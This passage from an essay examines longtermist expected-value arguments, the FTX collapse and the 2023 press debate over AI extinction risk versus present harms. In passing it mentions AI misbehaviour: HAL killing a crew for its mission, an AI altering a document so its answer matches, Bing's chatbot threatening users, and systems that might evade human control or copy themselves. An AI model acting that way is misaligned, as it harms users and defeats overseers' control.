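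The sum outweighs any present cause because a present cause can save at most the roughly 8 billion people alive today. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by about 10⁻⁴⁰ would count for as much as saving all 8 billion. This is the reasoning behind the phrase that annoyed Matthews most, that ending world poverty would be a "rounding error". The philosopher Brian Berkey was still using the phrase to explain longtermism to 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania.

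A more modest version of Bostrom's argument leaves out star travel and digital minds and assumes that 10¹⁶ people are still to come on Earth. Lowering extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 100 million lives. Carey points out that even if each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as the present one, together they would matter more. Anyone who rejects the argument has to reject something more basic, such as the idea that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death, or the practice of multiplying huge values by minute probabilities.

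### A wizard, a tornado and an election

Matthews objected to multiplying a tiny chance of preventing extinction by a huge number of future lives. People at the conference had told him that even a minute improvement in humanity's odds "saves way more lives than poverty reduction ever could". *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes his example of a wizard who asks for money to save humanity from extinction. By the reasoning he objected to, people who are almost certain the wizard is lying should still pay him if enough future lives are at stake, and should pay the next wizard too.

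Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging. Carey pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented it as an unsolved problem, not as advice, and that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years earlier. That clears MIRI, but Matthews was reporting what people had told him at a conference. Another attendee wrote under Carey's post that "people definitely used this reasoning".

Matthews also argued that nobody knows the probabilities well enough to do the sum. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ and save an expected 10³⁵ lives, or it might lower it by about 10⁻⁶⁶ and save a tiny fraction of one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. To show how small it is, he imagined a researcher about to switch on a lethal AI. In that second, a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him,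 terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and his lottery ticket wins for the second week running. A presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders also ends in a tie. Alexander put the odds of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the chance Matthews had suggested for the donation.

The joke makes a fair point, since a string of zeros can look cautious while expressing wild overconfidence. But ruling out an absurd number doesn't establish a sensible one, or show that the donation helps at all. Matthews noted that the obvious way to work on the problem was to do more AI research, which might bring the danger closer. If so, the 10⁵² lives magnify the harm as much as the benefit. Carey thought it would be odd if every approach, including political work and forecasting, turned out to raise the risk. He was probably right, but the AI companies that effective altruists helped to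 found may have raised the risk.

Carey's better reply was that the case doesn't need astronomical numbers. Surveys at the time found that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050. Carey borrowed a comparison from Wiblin, who put a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People don't accuse volunteers of falling for a philosophical trick when they act on odds that small.

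Even counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a project with the same 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction would save 800 lives in expectation. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death. At that rate, saving 800 lives would cost about $3.3 million. Anyone who believes that a $3 million project has those odds of preventing extinction should therefore rank it alongside the nets.

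It is hard to know whether any project has such a chance. Field trials support the figures for nets, but no trial can test whether a project prevents extinction. A commenter asked Carey's side for evidence that human-level AI would lead to something far more powerful, and that anyone could improve the outcome. They conceded that the last part was "harder", and pointed to some theoretical results, a popular book, meetings with governments and a growing group of researchers. In 2015 that was thin support for a chance of 1 in 10 million, though much better than any the wizard could offer.

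Advocates who rely on both arguments face a further problem. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics considers a model in which humanity runs the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. If *v* is the value of one century, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv/r*. A higher risk makes surviving this century less valuable, because humanity will probably die out in a later one. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, removing all of this century's danger is worth five times the value of a single century, which is a lot but far less than Bostrom's totals. Longtermists can answer that the danger is temporary and will fall sharply once people have learned to control AI, but they then have to defend that forecast too. The dispute matters little to people who care mainly about those alive now.

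Matthews has since changed his mind about AI, though not obviously about the calculation. In his 2026 essay he calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015 to dismiss the technology. He had assumed that if it mattered so much, more computer scientists and financial institutions would be preparing for it. Three of the then-unknown people he met at the conference were Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, on its fund for economic growth, so he isn't a neutral witness. He concedes that these people foresaw the importance of AI, but that doesn't settle whether they have made it safer or done more good than the nets their money could have bought.

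### Longtermism meets the public

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which brought longtermism to a general audience. His argument was gentler than Bostrom's calculation: future people matter, there may be a great many of them, and people today can make their lives better or worse. Time put effective altruism on its cover. The New York Times printed an essay by MacAskill, and Musk told his Twitter followers that the book closely matched his own philosophy. In The New Yorker, Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled MacAskill as a likeable man who gave away most of what he earned. Yet in the subheading the magazine asked, as Matthews had seven years before, whether a movement that had set out to help the global poor and now fretted about runaway AI had lost its way.

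Readers who had recently lived through COVID-19 lockdowns were more receptive to the case for preparing for disasters that most people thought remote. 34th Street credits longtermists with recognising biosecurity as a major risk as early as 2014, and reports that Coefficient Giving spent $40 million before the pandemic.

The most persistent critic was Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who had attacked the view in Aeon and other magazines since 2021. Torres turned Bostrom's calculation into a choice between two buttons. One saves a billion living people from electrocution. The other reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount, and by Bostrom's figures a person should press that one. Torres feared that people who reasoned this way could come to excuse atrocities for the sake of an imagined future. The example works as a criticism of applying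 the arithmetic without limits. However, MacAskill's book rejects doing serious harm for the greater good, and the example does not apply to people who fear AI because of the danger to those alive now.

In a November 2022 essay for Wired, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, accused effective altruism of promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. Wealthy backers, she argued, funded both the race to build powerful systems and the people who warned about them, while the harms AI was already doing got less attention. She and Torres later grouped effective altruism and longtermism with other ideas under the acronym TESCREAL, including transhumanism, the belief that people should enhance themselves with technology. In their 2024 paper, the British magazine New Humanist reported, they described these ideas as "direct descendants of first-wave eugenics".

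The resemblance is partly real. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. But many people who worry about losing control of AI have no wish to live forever or settle the galaxy. The Centre for Effective Altruism told New Humanist that effective altruism and longtermism are best seen as separate philosophies. They are separate in principle, but in 2022 reporters had difficulty telling them apart because MacAskill was the best-known advocate of both and a single very rich donor was paying for both.

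### November 2022

That donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill had met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interested in animal welfare. MacAskill had persuaded him to earn to give. A decade later, his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had made him a fortune that peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion.

In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year to work on AI, engineered pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects, and as much as $1 billion if it found enough good projects. By September it had committed about $160 million and was offering prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its position on AI. Separately, Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Critics could point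 to both the fund's grants and this investment as proof that his money was behind the concern about AI, although the investment was a stake in a business and not a grant for safety research.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of the finances of Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff and MacAskill had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to surrender $11 billion.

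The financial scandal became a story about moral philosophy within days. Bankman-Fried had said that he went into finance to give money away, so journalists asked whether he had stolen for the same reason. MacAskill wrote that he was enraged at being deceived and pointed to passages where he had warned against letting good ends justify bad means. Critics of the movement's interest in AI could now cite a fraud as well, and Gebru's essay appeared less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Two years later, New Humanist still told a single story that ran from expected value and malaria nets through Bankman-Fried to longtermism and AI, and wrote that his fall had shown "the pitfalls of expected value".

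There is some evidence for that reading, since Bankman-Fried had described an appetite for risk that may well have extended to other people's deposits. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent but leave only about a 1 in 840 chance that anything survives. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later told the jury that he had talked about similar coin flips.

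But the example also shows that Bankman-Fried's conduct had little to do with the case for AI safety. People who fear extinction want to stop anyone from playing Cowen's game, and many of them think AI companies are already playing it. Many financiers with no interest in philosophy have also stolen from customers. The trial produced no evidence that the Future Fund's grantees had known where the money came from.

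Matthews returned to the subject in Vox, which had itself taken a grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. He blamed a culture he called "deeply immature and myopic", rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. The strongest later reporting supported him. In March 2023 Charlotte Alter wrote in Time that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years before the collapse. Those leaders had also helped him. MacAskill, for example, put him in touch with Musk, according to the AFP explainer in The Standard. The record supports a charge of poor judgement about a donor, which is serious for people who claim to be unusually good at judging where money should go.

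The damage to the movement's image lasted. A year after the bankruptcy, Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) repeated the old complaint in its headline. In 2015 critics had suspected the movement's members of being naive about computers. After FTX, reporters also had reason to ask where the movement's money came from and what the donors wanted in return.

### What happened to the money for nets

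Kaufman had described the underlying fear in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015). To an outsider, money spent on "preventing death-by-evil-robots" was money that could have bought bed nets. Coefficient Giving's accounts provide a partial test of whether such spending took money away from bed nets.

The funder announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, so its support peaked in the year the press discovered longtermism. Those figures alone don't look like displacement. But support then fell to an average of $100 million a year under a three-year, $300 million commitment made in October 2023, and GiveWell did not expect it to continue beyond 2025. Spending on AI, by contrast, doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Coefficient Giving reports that the part for technical safety research more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million.

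Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) attributes the 2023 cut to declining assets, better opportunities elsewhere and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". Its assets did decline, since Dustin Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company lost almost two-thirds of its market value in 2022. The shifting allocations could mean a move towards AI, but the funder doesn't say where the money went.

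A better measure of what global health lost is the funder's "bar", the least good a dollar must do for a health project to qualify. At a bar of 1,000x, a project must save a year of healthy life for $100 or less. In 2023 the funder raised the bar to about 2,100x, or about $48 per healthy year. Coefficient Giving returned it to 1,000x in July 2026. For almost three years, a programme that could save a healthy year for $80 did not qualify, although it would have before and would again now. Spending on AI was growing fast during part of that time. This is the best evidence that AI displaced global health spending, but a shortage of money would explain it equally well.

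Later events suggest that the size of the fortune mattered more than competition from AI. By December 2025 the assets of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had risen by about half in two years. In July 2026 the funder increased its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion, while also expanding its AI work. By mid-2026 GiveWell (2026) had already committed more than $400 million from all donors, nearly as much as in all of 2025. But the funder calls the $1 billion a "one-off surge" and has tied it to the value of some very volatile assets.

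At the Congo grant's cost per death averted, the $160 million that went to Resolution for AI research would have averted about 39,000 deaths, provided that GiveWell could have found more places in equal need. Such places did exist. Without the $276 million for nets, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no money for their next campaign. A donor who believes that Resolution will help prevent a catastrophe can accept that loss.

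Smaller donors may also have moved towards AI, but their giving would not appear in the funder's budgets. GiveWell had expected to raise $421 million from other sources in 2024 and raised $307 million. Either a shift to AI or an optimistic forecast could explain the shortfall. By their own account, the movement's members had not abandoned the poor. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would have directed the movement's resources to the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent to long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

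## Extinction warnings on the front page and the distraction argument, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and press coverage of AI then grew quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about AI online for two decades, mostly to people who already knew his work. In spring 2023 a reporter quoted him to the White House press secretary, and Time put the subject on its cover. Researchers who study the harm that AI already does replied that talk of extinction distracted from that harm.

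### Six months without a bigger model

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute signed by researchers and executives, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies didn't agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write safety rules for advanced AI. The signatories explained their worry by asking whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or to risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and job losses don't require superhuman AI, and the letter doesn't use the word "extinction".

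The institute dated the letter 22 March, but it became public early, on 28 March, after someone shared the embargoed text on social media. Three days later, in its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had added false names before anyone could check them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that the supposed signatories had included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a scornful critic of extinction warnings. The list had passed 1,100 names by 29 March and eventually reached 31,810.

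The letter had so many signatories that editors could choose which ones to emphasize. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, under a photograph of Musk. The British trade magazine Computing put the scientists first in its headline, *1000 researchers, CEOs*. When researchers whose paper the letter cited objected to it, press coverage again tied the letter to Musk, most plainly in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

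Reuters had reason to call the institute "Musk-backed", since the Musk Foundation was a major donor. PC Gamer reported that the foundation gave €3,531,696 in 2021, the largest listed donation. But in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that the institute received a cryptocurrency gift worth more than half a billion dollars the same year. If she is right, Musk's contribution was less than 1 per cent of that gift, and reporters who wrote about the institute's funding mentioned Musk, its most famous donor, but missed the largest.

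### A question at the White House

Yudkowsky did not sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which Time published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected the signatories but thought they were understating the danger and asking for too little. Time introduced him as a decision theorist who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field".

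His central claim, which Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted in full, was that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI in anything like the present circumstances, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought survival was possible in principle, but wrote in a passage that Futurism quoted that it "would require precision and preparation and new scientific insights", and he thought AI developers had none of these. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He thought governments should enforce it even against countries that hadn't agreed to it, by destroying a data centre from the air if they had to, and should accept some risk of nuclear war in doing so.

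Business Insider called the essay "alarming", and the passage on enforcement soon drew more attention than the rest. Futurism said Yudkowsky wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary", a phrase of its own. In the Techdirt column *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt referred to the essay by its line about the airstrike instead of its title, and accused Yudkowsky of "explicitly advocating violent solutions". He had proposed that states use force to uphold an international ban, which is different from urging readers to attack laboratories. But bombing another country's data centre could start a war, and critics could find that frightening without exaggerating it. Some effective altruists were also appalled.

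The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the subject at the daily press briefing. According to the White House (2023) transcript, he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as "one thousand of the world's smartest people" wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on safety, civil rights and civil liberties. Doocy then told her that an expert had said that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked if she agreed that this "does not sound good". Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and said his delivery was "quite something". Doocy replied, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" and asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. She answered that there was a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used at least five times.

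Doocy had left out Yudkowsky's condition that the AI be superhuman, so death seemed to follow from continuing to develop any AI at all. His last question brought in self-awareness, which matters to the plot of *The Terminator* but not to the argument for extinction risk. Other outlets then reported the joke. The Independent's headline, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), began with the laugh. The headline of Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* went on to mention the slaughter of all life "In Robot Apocalypse", and the article misdated the Thursday briefing to Friday.

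### Hinton, one sentence and a cover

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and newspapers called him the "godfather" of the field. He had not come to AI risk through the rationalists or effective altruism, and nobody could easily accuse him of basing his views only on films. According to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), he now expected AI to surpass people at persuasion, planning and scientific reasoning within five to 20 years.

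Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton left Google mainly to criticise it freely. Hinton objected to that reading on Twitter, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. The difference matters because a reader who thinks Hinton was exposing a bad company may conclude that a better company would solve the problem.

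In Britain, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote two weeks later that Hinton's warning had evoked "sci-fi blockbusters", and that people should learn to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They preferred to discuss the harms AI already causes and its use of resources, including the estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day that a medium-sized data centre uses for cooling. These concerns are serious. Hinton's forecast may also be wrong, but calling it science fiction does not address whether it is.

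On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, including Hinton, as did scholars from other fields and the heads of the leading AI companies. The statement was so short that editors could hardly misreport it, but it included no reasons, probability or remedy, so they had to find other material for their stories.

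A television presenter had told one of the signatories that, knowing nothing of the subject, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". BBC's *AI threats* took up the comparison and matched four of the Center for AI Safety's disaster scenarios to films. The centre had supplied one of the matches itself, by comparing humanity's possible dependence on machines to the pampered, immobile people in Pixar's *WALL-E*. The comparisons were more informative than the BBC's Terminator picture of 2012. The article used HAL from *2001* to explain misalignment, since HAL kills the crew to protect the mission he was given. It added a more ordinary example: an AI told to make its answer match a document might alter the document. It also quoted Stephanie Hare, an AI ethics researcher, who thought the statement irresponsible. "If you really think that, stop building it," she said of the signatories who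 ran AI companies.

Other editors were less careful. Weiss-Blatt quotes a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" that would "Rise Up Like the Terminator!" Time's June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. The cover left out the "risk" in the one-sentence statement and the condition in Yudkowsky's essay.

### The case for calling it a distraction

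Specialists were making the distraction argument before the boom in coverage. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, they worried that stories of superintelligence might crowd out pressing current issues. One said that vivid thought experiments make the danger "a very easy thing to talk about".

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell developed the worry into an argument in their reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter, published on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru had founded. The letter had cited their well-known 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the harm that large language models do and the mistake of crediting them with understanding.

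Their argument is about who is to blame for AI's harms. Companies build AI products from other people's data and the labour of badly treated workers, and then sell them. Describing such a product as a "powerful digital mind" exaggerates what it can do and encourages people to think that a being stands behind the words. People then trust its output too readily, and they blame the machine for dangers its makers should answer for. Regulators who accept this picture will prepare for an imaginary mind and ignore what the company is doing now. Meanwhile billionaires and professors discuss the future, and nobody asks the people AI is hurting today, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies have copied, migrants facing automated border controls, and moderators traumatised by the material they filter.

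This is a stronger argument than the familiar point that front-page space is limited. On this view, extinction stories would do harm even if newspapers had unlimited space, because they lead readers to blame the wrong party.

The four went too far in claiming that the letter addressed "none" of the ongoing harms. One of its questions is about propaganda, and the signatories asked for watermarks on synthetic media and for liability when AI causes harm. The reply itself credits them for proposing watermarks. But the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or copied data. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters. Another scholar whose work the letter cited told reporters that important risks short of extinction don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention".

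The four were also dismayed by the letter's "positive media coverage". Their reply received coverage too. Fox Business headlined its story *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, followed by one word quoted from the reply, "Fearmongering".

In late June the journal Nature took their side in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, the editors argue that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to own one, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complain that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, told them that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The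 editors wanted Britain's upcoming summit on AI safety to include researchers who study present harms and people from the communities most exposed to them.

The editors said much less about why extinction was unlikely. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sided in this case with people it labels "Doomster" because Nature had dismissed their concern "without engagement", though its author has no great sympathy for them.

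That omission affects the whole argument. Moving attention from a smaller problem to a larger one is not distraction, so anyone who makes the charge must believe that extinction is too unlikely, or too distant, to deserve the attention it gets. Price and Connelly (2023) made this objection within a month in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price (2024) developed it in *Big bang, low bar*. Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre that the BBC illustrated with a Terminator, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before it is acceptable to ignore it. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure in at most one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk near one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation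 as a better standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and regards even that as a crude upper limit for a risk to everyone on Earth.

Price has an obvious stake, and his rule has the same weakness that Dylan Matthews found in Bostrom's calculation, since a large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution. Price replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome such as human extinction. That estimate is high enough to put the burden of proof on people who would drop the subject, as Nature urged in its headline. It doesn't settle how much space editors should give extinction, or answer the complaint about who is invited to the summit.

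### What the headlines do to readers

People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean that it makes readers care less about present harms, uses up legislators' time, or takes research money. Each of these could be true without the others. Only the claim about readers has been tested directly in an experiment.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and another 4,800 Americans on 13 June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing.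 The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact. In the last, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the change in ratings that they attribute to the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could have produced such a change, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

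| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
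| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by about 7 per cent of the five-point scale. Most ratings for immediate harm also rose slightly, though only the rise in the first study was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

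One result in the second study suggests some distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, so chance is the most likely explanation. But half of the participants in the second study were British, while all those in the third were American, and participants rated one statement of each kind in the second study but all of them in the third. An effect confined to British readers is still possible. The paper's title says flatly that the stories "do not distract", but in the results section Hoes and Gilardi write only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is what their figures support.

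The design also makes distraction hard to detect. Participants can rate every danger highly, whereas a newspaper that leads on extinction has to give other stories less prominence. The control group read no headlines, but the critics worry about people who read about extinction instead of bias, week after week. Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of a spring of front-page coverage. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual readers that doesn't cover institutions, funding or regulators. The four "Stochastic Parrots" researchers and Nature's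 editors were concerned with regulation and who gets to speak about it, and hadn't rested their case on how individual readers rate risks.

### Legislators and research money

The fullest examination of the distraction argument as it applies to institutions is by Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. They divide the argument into four effects that extinction talk is said to have: it brings in hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

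Extinction warnings have not stopped politicians from addressing AI's present problems. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. At a White House briefing in March 2023, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answered a question about the death of everyone on Earth by citing a document on civil rights.

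These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms, but they can't show whether politicians would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, as the critics claim. Swoboda and colleagues concede that Britain's summit concentrated on existential risk, and compare it to a climate summit that leaves out air pollution. That is a fair defence of a specialised meeting, but it doesn't help a researcher on workplace surveillance who wanted to see the prime minister that month. Officials have limited time, and the advisers they listen to affect how they spend it. Reporters would press this point later in 2023, when they wrote about congressional fellows funded by the movement's donors.

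The claim about hype is weaker. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT explains that better than the warnings do. Some executives may still have found the warnings useful. Weiss-Blatt suspected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, of using them as advertising, since he had told an interviewer that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". A product that might end the world sounds powerful, but it also sounds like something governments should license, so a company that used this pitch would be taking a risk. The suspicion also doesn't fit most of the people who signed the May statement, who were academics with no job in the industry, according to Brauner and Chan.

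Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding, and that public interest in the subject, judging by internet searches, held steady or grew. This rules out a collapse, but ethics research might still have grown faster if extinction had not become fashionable. That depends on where the safety money would otherwise have gone, and much of it came from donors who had chosen AI over pandemics or malaria. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never heard of misalignment, they might well have bought more bed nets instead of funding studies of biased hiring software. But when a university or government has a fixed budget for AI research, funding one kind of work can easily leave less for the other.

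### Rules that would serve both

Time printed the most constructive reply in August, two months after its cover. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to draft the one-sentence statement and collect signatures for it, argued that present and future harms have common causes. One of their examples strongly supports this. An American health system used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software measured need by past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it ranked them as less needy and directed less care to them. The designers had unintentionally set a goal that differed from what they wanted. This is a small, documented case of the error that people in the extinction-risk movement fear on a far larger scale.

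Brauner and Chan also blame pressure to deploy systems before anyone has checked them. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with risk profiles to improve efficiency, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot for its Bing search engine that threatened and insulted users. In a race between companies, more powerful systems would also reach the market unchecked.

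If the causes are shared, some of the remedies should be too, and the proposals of 2023 do overlap.

| Measure | Future of Life Institute, pause letter | DAIR, reply to the letter | Brauner and Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Making companies answer for harm | Liability | Accountability for what their products put out | Agencies that enforce standards |
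| Letting outsiders see inside | Audits and certification | Disclosure of training data and model design | Independent audits |
| Monitoring large-scale computing | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Halting training beyond GPT-4 | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Audits are the clearest common ground. Outside auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan wanted similar audits to look for systems that could evade human control or copy themselves. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, proposed three U.S. policies meant to address both present and future harms.

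Agreement on audits leaves open what auditors should look for first. A team with a month to examine a model may not have time to test it both for discrimination and for an ability to help make biological weapons. Swoboda and colleagues admit such trade-offs exist. Cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data, for example, helps people now but may do nothing to keep a powerful system under control. The moratorium proposed in the pause letter would likewise have done little for gig workers, because the systems already managing their work would have kept running. Still, the two camps could have campaigned for much of the same legislation. They disagreed largely about which danger should justify it and who should take part in the decisions.

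### The communities that reporters left out

Weiss-Blatt was also unhappy with the coverage, but for different reasons than Gebru and her colleagues, who thought that extinction stories protected companies from regulation. She complained that journalists had spread these stories without telling readers where they came from, and that the stories had led to "stringent AI bills". In her Techdirt column, published soon after the pause letter, Weiss-Blatt, who had written a book on the press's turn against big technology firms, described the new fear as a business. She wrote that Altman used the fear to sell a product, while Yudkowsky and the effective-altruist institutes were selling the fear itself.

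She makes the better case in her later essay for Freethink. She argues that reporters quoted warnings of catastrophe but rarely mentioned that many came from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, or that Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried had paid for much of the work. She recommends that journalists ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. She also wants them to stop presenting AI's future as either paradise or apocalypse, avoid writing as if AI had human motives, and quote fewer of the loudest pundits.

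She thinks newsrooms had a motive for leaving the context out, because frightening stories drew readers. A Guardian journalist reported that his paper's article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion piece on best-case ones. An investor's essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read item on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Both claims come from the writers themselves, and they show what readers clicked on but not what editors were thinking.

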